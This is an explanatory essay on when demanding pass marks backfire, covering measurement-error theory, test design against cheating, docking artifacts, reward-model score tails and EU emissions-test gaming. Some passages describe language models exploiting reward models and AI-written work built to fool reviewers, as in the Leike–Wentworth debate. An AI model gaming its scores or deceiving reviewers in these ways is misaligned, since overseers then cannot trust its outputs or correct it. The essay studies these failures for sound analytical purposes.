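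With normal outcomes and errors, the correlation declines toward zero extremely slowly and stays positive. But it can turn negative if V is between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law. Suppose the density of the errors falls as 1/x⁵, so that errors above x average 4x/3. At a bar of 10, passing candidates with V = 0 have an average score of 13.3, while those with V = 1 average 13. The worse candidates needed errors above 10 rather than 9 to pass, and power-law errors exceed a higher cutoff by more on average.

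A demanding threshold can do worse than a lower one. But Thomas and Kwa state that if V and X are independent, selecting on the score never does worse on average than choosing at random. They leave the proof to their readers.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the power-law case to derive a cautious rule for how selective a designer can be. If the overall correlation between score and outcome is 0.9, it may be counterproductive to accept fewer than about half the candidates. If it is 0.99, the limit is about 14%. Safely accepting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, which few real tests could reach.

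The rule depends on true outcomes having a limit. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the outcomes a power-law distribution too, with a lighter tail than the errors, harm appeared only when about one candidate in 4 million passed. A designer following the rule would have stopped at one in 256. Designers therefore can't determine where to stop from a correlation alone.

### When the error depends on the candidate

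The theorems and the mixture all assume that errors affect good and bad candidates alike. This is plausible when a busy machine delays every program at random, but much less so for gaming, because candidates who can't pass honestly have the most reason to look for an exploit.

One reader who reviewed Thomas and Kwa's post mainly objected that a measure chosen because it tracks the outcome among ordinary candidates may be unrelated to the outcome elsewhere, or even inversely related to it. For example, an expert can usually judge a research proposal well, but not one written with superhuman skill to manipulate the expert. The reviewer did not expect such errors to behave like independent noise.

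*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model produces one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 because the score also rewards an irrelevant feature that is especially strong in the third answer. Score and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 raises the average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.88, but requiring at least 0.63 lowers it to 0.4, because only the rare worst answer passes.

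Dependence between the true outcome and the error isn't always harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the two as jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. When the bar m is high, the average true outcome among passing candidates is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). If a = 4 and b = 1, this is 0.8m when the two are independent and 0.71m when c = 1. If a is greater than b, the average outcome among passing candidates rises without limit as the bar rises, even though the outcome's correlation with the score in that group falls toward zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the *benign* Goodhart's law.

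The proviso matters for gaming. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, errors vary more than real performance, and weaker candidates tend to have larger errors. The formula then gives −0.25m, so a higher bar selects worse candidates even though every distribution is normal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case, in which the true outcome is never negative and averages 1, and large errors are more likely when the outcome is lower. If the chance of an error exceeding x is 1/x², the average outcome among candidates who pass a bar of 100 is about 0.0001. If the chance is 1/x³, it is about 0.000001. The average is lower with the lighter tail because an extreme error is then stronger evidence of a bad candidate. Majka and El-Mhamdi call a result "strong" only when the outcome falls to its minimum, as it does here, which is a stricter use of the word than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's.

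A designer could easily miss such a pattern. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a test whose errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the true outcome, yet the average outcome among passing candidates falls without limit as the threshold rises. The errors differ only in their tails, which are heaviest for the worst candidates.

Even when errors are normally distributed, high scores don't stay trustworthy if bad candidates' scores are more spread out than good ones'. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, compare the scores of right and wrong answers. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, the right answers' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Among answers that score above 1, right ones outnumber wrong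 ones by two to one. Above 3 the numbers are equal, and above 6 there are 110 wrong answers for every right one.

Yano and colleagues estimate how many candidates it takes for the best wrong answer to score as high as the best right one. Their formula is exp(d²/(2s²)), where d is the difference between the average scores and s is the difference between the standard deviations. In this example it gives about 7 candidates. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.25 instead, it would give about 3,000, so a modest change in the spread of wrong answers' scores can determine whether a test is usable.

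Kwa and colleagues accept the objection, writing that independence seems not to hold in practice and that the obvious ways of relaxing it make their results false. In their counterexample, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 if V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If every candidate had that normal error, a score of t would imply an average V of t/5, which rises without limit as t increases. Measuring the best and worst candidates without error makes the selection worse at high thresholds. The average V among passing candidates then approaches 1 as the threshold rises, because among candidates measured with error, those with V just below 1 need the smallest errors to pass. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but their conclusion holds because the average is bounded either way.)

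The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed, which should have kept high scores trustworthy if the errors were independent of the true outcome. Yet earlier experiments had found that training hard against such models eventually makes the true outcome worse. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the two are dependent, with high-error outputs tending to have features that people actively dislike, and they call for more research into why.

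The scores of candidates already known to be bad are the most informative data for a designer. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting how quickly bad candidates become rarer as the score rises, since overall accuracy can hide problems among the high scores. In one of their simulations, the score ranked pairs of candidates correctly 83% of the time, but selection still went wrong in large pools. They also prove that good results in a pool of any given size can't rule out a collapse in a larger one. For gaming, these data are incomplete, because they include only the exploits that someone has already found.

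## The case that the test's designer can make gaming the dearer route

The first two positions take the test as given. Economists who study test design and auditing start with the designer, who decides what candidates can see, how often someone checks a pass and what a cheat stands to lose. These decisions largely determine how difficult and risky gaming is. On this view, a demanding threshold is safe as long as the designer makes gaming correspondingly harder or riskier.

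### How much deterrence a bar requires

In the cost model, honest work costs no more than gaming at a threshold T if the fixed cost of gaming, F, is at least (T − 0.5)². Finding the exploit contributes 25 units to F, which is just enough at a threshold of 5.5. At a threshold of 10, F must be at least 90.25, so the designer has to add another 65.25. If the designer does this with a penalty and catches one cheat in ten, the penalty must be about 650 units, or six and a half times the 100 units of effort an honest pass takes.

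| Threshold | Fixed cost needed | Amount the designer must add | Penalty if 10% of cheats are caught | Penalty if 50% are caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 90.25 | 65.25 | 652.5 | 130.5 |
| 15 | 210.25 | 185.25 | 1,852.5 | 370.5 |
| 20 | 380.25 | 355.25 | 3,552.5 | 710.5 |

Deterrence therefore has to rise faster than the threshold. If a designer doubles the threshold from 10 to 20 and leaves the penalty unchanged, candidates game the test and do almost no real work.

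Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, set out the economic theory behind this calculation. He argued that a theory of crime can extend the economist's usual analysis of choice, without special accounts of criminal psychology. The public then has to decide how much to spend on police and courts, which affects the chance of a conviction, and the size and form of the punishment. In the table, a designer who catches half of all cheats instead of a tenth needs only a fifth of the penalty. Because checks cost much more than threats, it is tempting to check rarely and punish severely.

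However, a penalty can't take more than a candidate has to lose. If that is at most 200 units, F can't exceed 225 even when the designer catches every cheat, and candidates are better off gaming the test than passing honestly once the bar is above 15.5. Penalties also don't prevent artifacts, because a candidate that passes because of a flaw nobody knew about never weighed the risk.

A flat penalty also gives someone who has already decided to cheat no extra penalty for cheating more. If the expected penalty were instead 9 for each unit of the gap, the total burden of gaming would rise from 1 to 10 a unit. Honest work would then remain the less burdensome choice up to a bar of 10, and candidates who gamed a higher bar would still do 5 units of real work instead of 0.5. At a bar of 20, the expected penalty would have to be 29 a unit, a much gentler rise than in the table. The drawback is that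 the designer has to measure the size of the gap, whereas a flat penalty only requires evidence that someone cheated.

### Which results to check

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asks when a check is worth paying for. In one version of his model, an investor puts money into a firm's project, and only the firm knows the return. An audit would reveal it but use up resources. The best contract with a fixed audit rule has the firm pay a set sum, with an audit only when the firm declares that its return was too low to pay. A successful firm can't gain by claiming a low return, because the audit would expose the lie.

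With a pass mark, candidates instead gain by looking better than they are, so the designer needs to check only those who pass. A demanding threshold makes this much easier because fewer candidates pass. In the earlier calculation with 10 million candidates, about 100,000 passed at the lowest threshold and 101 at the highest. A designer able to run 1,000 thorough checks could cover 1% of passes in the first case and all of them in the second. So as the threshold rises and stronger deterrence is needed, the chance of catching a cheat can rise too.

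This only works while passes are rare. If the bar is above the switch point and every candidate can find the exploit, the designer has to check every candidate. Townsend also shows that random audits can do better than a fixed rule, which helps a designer who can't check every pass. But he assumes that audits never make mistakes, and if candidates can fool the auditor, the audit has the same weakness as the test.

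### A stricter standard for candidates who cheat

In *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022), the designer expects cheating and builds the test accordingly. Car emissions are the main example. Let s be the amount by which a car beats the legal limit, so that a car complies if s is zero or more. The manufacturer values approval at 1, whatever s is. It knows how the test works and can secretly make the car test as though s were a higher value, t. The further t is from s, the more this costs. The regulator sees only the test result, then approves or rejects the car.

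Suppose s is equally likely to be anywhere from −3 to 2, so that 40% of cars comply, and that raising the measured value by d costs 2d/(1 + d). Raising it by 1 then costs 1, which is the value of approval. If the test passes every car that measures zero or more, falsifying the results is profitable for cars with s between −1 and 0, and a third of the cars that pass break the limit.

Now the regulator raises the operating standard from 0 to 1 but keeps the legal limit at 0. A car that breaks the limit needs a boost of more than 1, which costs more than approval is worth, so its manufacturer gives up. A car between 0 and 1 complies with the law but would fail an honest test. It needs a boost of less than 1, so its manufacturer falsifies the result to pass. The regulator therefore approves every compliant car and no others.

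Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, and they prove that the best test has to rely on it when the regulator can't detect cheating. Such a test is hard on manufacturers who would otherwise be honest, because they have to cheat to get a good car approved. In one of their examples, falsification can use up more than half of what the manufacturer would have gained under perfect information.

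### Why the best test lets some bad candidates through

A stricter standard is not always enough. Suppose falsification costs less, at 1.3d/(1 + d). The strictest possible standard is 2, the value of the best car, and falsifying a car's result from 0 to 2 costs only 0.87. With a simple cutoff at 2, falsification is worthwhile for every car above −1.33, and 40% of the cars that pass break the limit.

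The best test gives some of these cars a small chance of approval if their manufacturers don't falsify the result. A car just below the legal limit passes 13% of the time. Cheating would raise that to 100%, but the gain of 0.87 is no more than the cost of cheating. Worse cars cost more to falsify, so their manufacturers need less inducement to be honest, and the chance of approval falls to zero at −1.33. With these chances, manufacturers are indifferent between cheating and not cheating, and slightly higher chances would make honesty the better choice. Just under 4% of the cars that pass this test break the limit, compared with 40% under the simple cutoff.

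If the cost falls again, to d/(1 + d), the best test also has to reject a fifth of compliant cars, because guaranteeing them a pass would make falsification too tempting for makers of the worst cars. If falsification is free and the regulator can't detect it, the regulator can't learn anything from any test.

The model leaves out real improvement, since each car's s is fixed. It shows how to sort good candidates from bad ones, but not how to get candidates to improve. The regulator also has to know roughly what falsification costs, and the argument for a stricter standard assumes that larger lies cost more than smaller ones. That assumption is reasonable for many physical tests, but it fails for an agent that can stop the clock, so a stricter standard wouldn't deter one.

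### What detection adds

Perez-Richet and Skreta then suppose the regulator can see how much falsification occurs but not which cars it affects. If the regulator could commit to rejecting everything at the first sign of cheating, it would get a perfect result. The harder case is a regulator that can't make that commitment and will approve any group of cars that does no harm on balance.

Their simplest example has 900 good cars and 2,700 bad ones. The regulator gains 1 from each good car it approves and loses 1 from each bad one, and falsification is free. With a pass-or-fail test, the manufacturer gets 900 bad cars through as good. The regulator knows that half of the 1,800 passing cars are bad, but it breaks even by approving them all, so it has no reason to refuse and gains nothing from the test.

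A test with three grades does better. It gives the middle grade to a third of good cars and a ninth of bad cars. The remaining good cars get the high grade, and the remaining bad cars get the low grade.

| Cars | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, without cheating | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| Bad, without cheating | 0 | 300 | 2,400 |
| Good, with 900 bad cars falsified | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| Bad, with 900 bad cars falsified | 600 | 500 | 1,600 |

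Without cheating, the regulator breaks even on the middle grade and approves it along with the high grade, a total of 1,200 cars. If the manufacturer falsifies 900 bad cars, the middle grade contains more bad cars than good ones, so the regulator rejects it and approves only the 1,200 cars in the high grade. Since the manufacturer gains nothing by cheating, it may as well be honest, and the regulator gets a net benefit of 600, two-thirds of what perfect information would bring.

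Detection works here because cheating lowers the value of a grade the manufacturer was already relying on. More grades give the regulator more leverage. In the version with only good and bad cars, the best such test provides at least half the value of perfect information, even when falsification is free. A test with three grades provides at least 80% of the value of the best test.

### When a second test helps

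A designer can also make gaming harder by adding tests. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 can exploit a flaw in the first test, and one in 100,000 can exploit a flaw in the second. If the two flaws are independent, only one candidate in 10 billion can exploit both. If both tests have the same flaw, the rate is still one in 100,000, so the second test adds expense without making gaming harder.

Most pairs of tests fall between full independence and complete overlap, and even a small overlap can greatly increase the number of false passes. Suppose 1% of the candidates who fool the first test also fool the second. Then one candidate in 10 million fools both, a thousand times the rate under full independence. If one candidate in 10 million can pass honestly, half of all passes are still false. Making the second test more accurate in general won't help unless it also reduces the overlap.

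The same reasoning applies to candidates who choose between cheating and honest work. If each test has its own flaw, a candidate has to find a separate exploit for each test and falsify each score. In the cost model, a second test raises the bar at which candidates switch to gaming from 5.5 to about 8.1, and a third raises it to about 10.2. At a bar of 10, three independent tests therefore deter gaming as well as a 650-unit penalty would, and a candidate with real performance of 10 passes all three without extra effort. If one exploit works on every test, adding tests hardly changes the point at which candidates switch.

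A second test helps if it can fail for different reasons than the first. The ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged would have passed a second test on fresh numbers between 0 and 1, but a single negative number would have exposed it. Timing a program again on another machine catches a fault in the first machine but not an exploit in the timing code that both machines run. Two auditors may share a flaw if the firm they inspect pays them both, so an experiment in Gujarat, India, changed who paid pollution auditors.

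It is also harder to keep tests independent against deliberate gaming than against accidents. A candidate skilled enough to beat one test is more likely than average to beat another, and a candidate who knows about both can look for an exploit that works on both.

### Is checking easier than producing?

All these designs need someone who can tell a real success from a false one with reasonable effort. If checking takes as much effort as the work itself, a designer may be better off doing the work. Some tasks are clearly easier to check than to do, and *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku puzzles. AI researchers disagree about how far this extends, mainly because some hope to hand AI safety research to AI systems and have people check the results.

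Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields. Buyers can compare smartphones that they could never build, and employers judge work in much less time than it takes to do. His most specific evidence comes from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, where a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. Separate committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of papers would agree 62.5% of the time, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Agreement also doesn't show that reviewers are hard to fool.

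Leike acknowledges exceptions that matter for gaming. Nutritional supplements often lack the ingredients on the label, because customers would need laboratory equipment to find out. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. If a reviewer can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it may be easier than finding a deliberately hidden flaw.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, centered his objection on deception in an exchange under Leike's earlier post *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). He argued that selecting research plans that look good to a reviewer also selects plans that fool the reviewer. Only a tiny fraction of the ten-page documents that would impress a reviewer are also correct, because correctness is a further and complicated requirement. Another commenter illustrated this with hypothetical numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible texts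 look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are right, a text picked at random from the promising ones has only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being right, and selecting harder for a promising appearance won't improve that chance.

Paul Christiano, who also works on AI alignment, replied that by the same count human researchers should fail too, since most of the impressive documents a person could write are also wrong. Wentworth answered that people can examine the reasoning behind their own conclusions, whereas faking a line of reasoning that people can follow might be easier for an AI system than using one. Christiano thought the difference lay in the quality of the review. In his view, fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but good work soon becomes easier in a long review with well-informed critics. Wentworth agreed that this was where they differed.

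Christiano's argument is about effort, and Wentworth's is about how many false answers exist. Wentworth's count would be decisive if answers were drawn at random from everything that impresses a reviewer, but neither people nor AI systems produce work that way. The count matters more when a system is trained for a long time on the reviewer's approval, because training reinforces whatever gets approval most easily. Leike himself thought it unlikely that people could reliably tell good proposals from bad ones unaided. He put more hope in AI assistance because, as he explained in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a reviewer can confirm a bug that a model points out much more easily than find it.

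Wentworth restated the case in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that close research into almost anything in his house would reveal a flaw he would have paid to avoid, such as neck soreness slowly caused by his desk and screen. Buyers don't notice such flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Commenters objected that this shows checking is hard but not that it is harder than producing, since testing a chair is still easier than building one. Wentworth replied that one essential property that nobody can verify is enough to make the check fail.

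For a test with a pass mark, that reply matters more than the general comparison. The designer needs to be able to check the property the threshold applies to, but checking doesn't have to be easier in every field. Wentworth accepts that checking is easy where people have precise definitions, as in mathematics and much of physics, and a program's speed is closer to those cases than a safety proposal is.

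The designer can also refuse work that is hard to check. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it does. Someone who needs a program that stops can still accept only programs that obviously do, much as a proof checker rejects an argument with a missing step even if its conclusion is true. Such a test will reject some good work, and candidates will have to put effort into making their work easy to check as well as good.

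## Are measurement errors large enough to fill the top scores?

How much a designer needs to spend on checks depends partly on how often the measurement is badly wrong when nobody is trying to cheat. Drug discovery offers unusually good evidence, because molecules can't try to pass a test, and chemists can make the highest-scoring ones and see whether they work. AI researchers have less direct evidence from reward models, which score other models' answers during training.

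### How docking ranks molecules

Most drugs work by binding to a protein. Molecular docking predicts which molecules will bind before anyone makes them. A program places a three-dimensional model of each molecule in a pocket on the protein, tries thousands of positions and shapes, and scores the best fit it finds. The score combines the attraction between molecule and protein with a penalty for stripping away the water around the molecule. *Ten quick tips to perform meaningful and reproducible molecular docking calculations* stresses that the score is only an estimate. It often leaves out entropy, including the freedom of movement a molecule loses when it binds.

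Chemists may dock billions of molecules, but they can usually make and test only a few dozen or a few hundred, so the size of the library sets the threshold. Choosing 100 molecules means taking one in 10,000 from a library of a million, but one in 10 million from a library of a billion. Between 2016 and 2023, the number of molecules that chemists could readily buy or order grew from 3.5 million to more than 29 billion.

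### Artifacts at the top of the list

In 2023, the chemist Brian Shoichet and two colleagues examined how docking results change as libraries grow. They docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, proteins through which cells receive chemical signals, then drew random subsets of increasing size from each library, starting at 100,000 molecules. Each tenfold increase in size improved the scores of the top 5,000 molecules by about the same amount.

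The very best scores improved faster than that because of approximations in the scoring, not because the molecules fit the receptors unusually well. Against the dopamine D4 receptor, the usual artifact was a strained shape that a real molecule would rarely adopt. Against the sigma-2 receptor, some molecules had too small a penalty for shedding water, and many had a hydrogen atom in the wrong place, which made them the wrong tautomer. When the chemists docked 1.3 billion molecules against sigma-2, more than 98% of the top 100 were the wrong tautomer. Beyond the top 100,000, artifacts almost disappeared.

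Docking also makes many ordinary errors of moderate size, which affect molecules throughout the list. Together with the rare artifacts, they produce a distribution like the earlier mixture, in which a few large errors dominated the top scores.

Shoichet and his colleagues illustrate this with an artifact rate of 0.001%, or one molecule in 100,000. A library of a million molecules then contains 10 artifacts, and a library of a billion contains 10,000. If artifacts outscore everything else and chemists test the top 100 molecules, they waste 10 tests with the smaller library and all 100 with the larger one. The team also ran simulations that drew the artifacts' scores from two different distributions, and artifacts came to dominate the top ranks in both.

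Chemists usually check a docking setup beforehand by seeing whether it ranks known binders above decoys, which are similar molecules that they presume don't bind. For one of the three receptors, the check used 47 known binders and 2,050 decoys. If artifacts occur at a rate of one in 100,000, a set of decoys that size has only about a 2% chance of containing any. Fixing the flaws found in one project may not help much with the next, because the type of artifact changes from protein to protein.

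### Choosing from lower ranks

One remedy is to choose molecules from a wider range of scores. Shoichet and his colleagues simulated choosing 20 molecules from each of five bands: the top 100, the rest of the top 1,000, and so on down to the top million. In large libraries, this reduced artifacts from 100% of the chosen molecules to between 25% and 50%. For example, if 1,000 artifacts outscore everything else, they fill the first two bands and make up 40 of the 100 choices. If there are 10,000, they also fill the third band and make up 60, so the bands have to widen as the library grows.

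Choosing molecules from lower ranks sacrifices little in docking because the hit rate, the share of tested molecules that prove active, levels off at high scores. For the D4 and sigma-2 receptors, chemists tested about 500 molecules from across the range of scores and found this plateau. A molecule ranked 500,000th in a library of a billion may therefore be about as likely to bind as an accurately scored molecule near the top. If the true outcome kept improving with the score, choosing from lower ranks would miss some of the best candidates.

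### Rescoring with a different method

The other remedy is to rescore the best molecules by a method with different flaws. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024), a later project by Shoichet and collaborators, tested this idea, and Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) gives the detailed results. The project started from a screen of 1.71 billion molecules against AmpC, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist antibiotics. Chemists had already made and tested more than 1,400 of the high-scoring molecules, and the researchers rescored these with FACTS, which models the surrounding water differently. When they plotted the two scores together, most of the true hits fell into one cluster. Of the 268 molecules outside the cluster, 262 showed no activity even at a high concentration.

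They then applied the method to nine other targets, where it flagged between 7% and 19% of the original hits as likely artifacts. For six targets, none of the flagged molecules was a strong binder, and for the other three, just one was.

These tests used known results, so the researchers also made predictions about 128 very high-scoring AmpC molecules that nobody had tested. FACTS flagged 39 of them, and all 39 proved inactive. Of the other 89, 51 were active. Discarding the flagged molecules would have raised the hit rate from 40% to 57%.

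The choice of second method mattered, and a check that takes more computing isn't necessarily better, even when it differs from the original test. One method that takes more computing than FACTS caught at most 24 artifacts and wrongly flagged nine true binders. Another, which simulates the energy of binding in much more detail, caught 37 and flagged none of the confirmed hits.

Sindt, Bret and Rognan (2025) reported a less encouraging result in *On the Difficulty to Rescore Hits from Ultralarge Docking Screens*. They applied eight rescoring methods, including ones based on machine learning and quantum mechanics, to ten sets of laboratory-tested hits. None of the methods reliably distinguished binders from inactive molecules across all ten sets.

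The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Shoichet's group looked for molecules on which two methods strongly disagree, while Sindt and colleagues tried to identify every inactive molecule, including those whose scores had ordinary errors. A second method can catch a large artifact without being accurate enough to separate a weak binder from a molecule that narrowly fails to bind. Rescoring can therefore remove the errors that make a very demanding threshold fail, but many false passes will remain.

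### Better results from larger libraries

Artifacts aren't a reason for chemists to go back to small libraries. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared the 1.7-billion-molecule AmpC screen with an earlier screen of 99 million. The larger library produced about fifty times as many inhibitors, and they were more potent. Hit rates and potency also improved steadily with the docking score. According to *Virtual screening. Validated*, a commentary on the work, the hit rate was 22.4% in the larger screen and 11.4% in the smaller one. When 44 molecules from each were compared, the larger library's rate was 47.7%.

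The smaller screen's hit rate is very uncertain because it comes from five hits among 44 molecules. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 24%, so the doubling could be partly luck. The steady improvement with score is stronger evidence because it comes from within the larger screen, where chemists tested 1,521 molecules. Most of those scored in the top 1%, but 1% of 1.7 billion is 17 million molecules. Scores can be informative across a band that wide even if artifacts fill the top 100.

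Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026), in *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, found a similar benefit in potency but not in hit rate. They docked 7 million molecules and then 2.6 billion against a receptor that responds to cannabis-like compounds. About 17% of the molecules tested from each library were hits, but the best from the larger library bound more than 14 times as strongly as the best from the smaller one. Part of that difference may come from testing more molecules from the larger library (290 instead of 34), which gave more chances to find a strong binder. The two screens also used different structures of the receptor.

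In the larger screen, 164 million molecules scored well enough to continue. The chemists filtered these by shape, predicted contacts with the receptor and other criteria, which left about 75,000. They then grouped similar molecules and inspected the groups by eye before choosing 327 to make. Even after all this, the correlation between docking score and binding strength was very weak. The success of large libraries is therefore evidence for docking combined with filters and human judgment, and may not hold for the score alone.

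Libraries are still growing. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* describes a search method that docks only a small fraction of a library, and estimates that it could search a trillion molecules in less than a month on 5,000 processors. At the illustrative rate of one artifact per 100,000 molecules, a library of that size would contain 10 million artifacts. Stopping the search early gave substantially higher hit rates in the laboratory. The paper suggests this is because the search finds large families of similar molecules first, and these may be more promising.

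### False signals in laboratory assays

Laboratory tests can also give false positives. Many assays detect activity through a change in light, so a compound that fluoresces can look active without affecting the protein. Other compounds react with the assay's ingredients or clump into particles that trap proteins indiscriminately. *Absolute Binding Free Energy Calculations between the SARS-CoV‑2 Main Protease* lists these among the common false positives of large laboratory screens, along with pan-assay interference compounds, which produce false signals in many unrelated assays.

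In the cannabinoid project, eight of the 34 molecules from the smaller library passed the first laboratory test. Rachman and colleagues then checked whether any of the eight formed clumps. Two formed particles and also blocked an unrelated enzyme, an effect that depended on whether detergent was present. Detergent breaks up clumps but shouldn't stop a molecule from binding normally, so they dropped both. A quarter of the first passes were probably false, although the sample is very small.

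These artifacts are much more common than one in 100,000, so chemists have seen them often enough to know what causes them and to test for them routinely. A rare docking artifact, by contrast, may first appear among the molecules someone has already chosen to make.

Conventional laboratory screens test up to about 2 million compounds, but researchers can pool a billion if they label each one with a strand of DNA. *vScreenML v2.0* notes that many apparent hits from these pools show no activity when chemists remake them without the DNA. In some cases, the label had helped the compound bind. Remaking the compound is a good second test because it removes the part of the measurement that may have caused the error.

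### The tails of reward models

At first, reward models seemed to have no comparable problem. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues had one reward model score 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the scores were approximately normal. A second model's scores for random strings of text fragments were also close to normal. The first model's scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to interpret because one outlier could have indicated a heavy tail. The researchers gave that result less weight because a chatbot's output is a more realistic starting point than random strings.

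Samples of this size could easily miss artifacts as rare as those in the docking example. If one text in 100,000 received a hugely inflated score, a sample of 16,000 would have an 85% chance of containing none. Kwa and colleagues partly addressed this by searching directly for high-scoring strings. The highest-scoring string they found scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the language model's usual output, and that model would almost never have written it. This is reassuring about the one reward model they searched, though a different search might have found something worse.

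Later work on ordinary outputs mostly agrees with them. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that the distribution of reward scores is often lopsided overall, but that its upper tail closely follows a normal curve. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the tail separately for each prompt. Using only the few highest scores describes the extreme tail best but makes the estimate noisy.

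*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how misleading estimates of tail shape can be. Zhou studied automatic toxicity scores for text from four language models, using an index that is positive for heavy tails and about zero for light ones. In a trial with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The smaller sample had passed a standard test of statistical fit.

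Even the larger sample produced misleading indices, between 0.9 and 1.2, which suggested very heavy tails. The toxicity scores were probabilities, which can't exceed 1, and this limit distorted the estimates. When Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no limit, the indices fell to between −0.18 and zero.

That conversion leaves the scores in the same order, so the same candidates pass a given threshold. A designer therefore can't judge whether a high threshold is safe just from whether the raw scores have a heavy or light tail. The theorems about tails assume that the score is the true outcome plus an error, both in the same units, and few reward models have scores on such a scale. A designer learns more by comparing high scores with an independent measure of quality.

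Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a language model to exploit weaknesses in one of these reward models, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The trained model's reward kept rising, while the rating from a separate reward model rose at first and then fell. A stricter penalty for departing from the original model's behavior reduced the heavy tail and prevented the decline. The tail therefore depends on both the measure and how the candidates are produced, so a sample of ordinary outputs may not reveal the tail that training will produce.

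A designer who only picks the best of many ordinary answers still needs to know when to stop. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing which answers are right. They fit two normal curves to the scores, assume that the curve with the higher average represents the right answers, and estimate when the best wrong answer will score as high as the best right one. Their experiments with real reward-model scores were consistent with the theory. The rule would probably not warn of artifacts like those in docking, because a flaw that affects one answer in 100,000 would hardly change either curve before it produced the winning score.

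## Does the gap grow when a real target is tightened?

Companies and hospitals, unlike molecules, can change their behavior in response to a pass mark. European carmakers are an unusually well-documented case because researchers can compare a car's test result with the fuel it burns on the road. The best counterexample is a waiting-time target for English emergency departments, where staff gamed the measure but patients still seem to have benefited.

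### The emissions test and the 2007 target

Before 2017, a new car's official carbon dioxide (CO2) figure in the EU came from a laboratory procedure, the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations on a chassis dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for cars, while instruments captured the exhaust. In a separate test, the car coasted down from speed so that its air resistance could be measured. Because CO2 emissions are proportional to fuel use, the procedure also produced the fuel consumption figure on the car's label.

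For about a decade, these figures informed buyers but no EU rule limited them. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, report that in 2007 the EU announced a limit on the sales-weighted average CO2 figure of each carmaker's new cars. It passed the law in 2009 and phased in the limit between 2012 and 2015. No carmaker met the limit at the time of the announcement, and carmakers would have faced an average fine of 1,250 euros per car if they had left their cars unchanged. France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands also began to base car taxes on the same figures.

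Carmakers could easily improve their test results. They paid the outside laboratories that ran the tests, and the rules didn't expressly forbid modifying the test car. According to press and industry accounts, carmakers took out optional equipment to save weight, taped over seams in the bodywork, removed side mirrors and overinflated the tires. They could also tune an engine to the exact speeds of the test.

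These tricks cost about the same no matter how many cars a company sells, whereas a more efficient engine adds to the cost of every car. Suppose preparing a special test car costs 1 million euros and a real improvement with the same effect on the score costs 300 euros per car. For a model that sells 100,000 cars, the trick costs 10 euros per car. As in the earlier cost model, real improvements also get more expensive as the limit tightens.

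### What Dutch fuel records show

To measure the true outcome, Reynaert and Sallee used records from a Dutch company that provides fuel cards, mostly to people with company cars. A driver swipes the card at the pump and types in the car's odometer reading, so two consecutive visits show how much fuel the car used and how far it went. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million visits by about 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015.

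They define the gap as the percentage by which fuel consumption on the road exceeds the official figure. A car rated at 4 liters per 100 kilometers that uses 6 on the road has a gap of 50%. The average gap stayed between 12% and 20% for models released between 1998 and 2006, then rose to almost 55% for models released in 2014. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65% of the improvement the laboratories had recorded since the policy began was false.

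The gap grew for all the major carmakers and was largest at Renault, Toyota and Ford. It grew by similar amounts across each year's models. This makes sense under a limit on the fleet average, because a lower figure for any car helps the company comply. Reynaert and Sallee add that a trick developed for one model probably works on most others.

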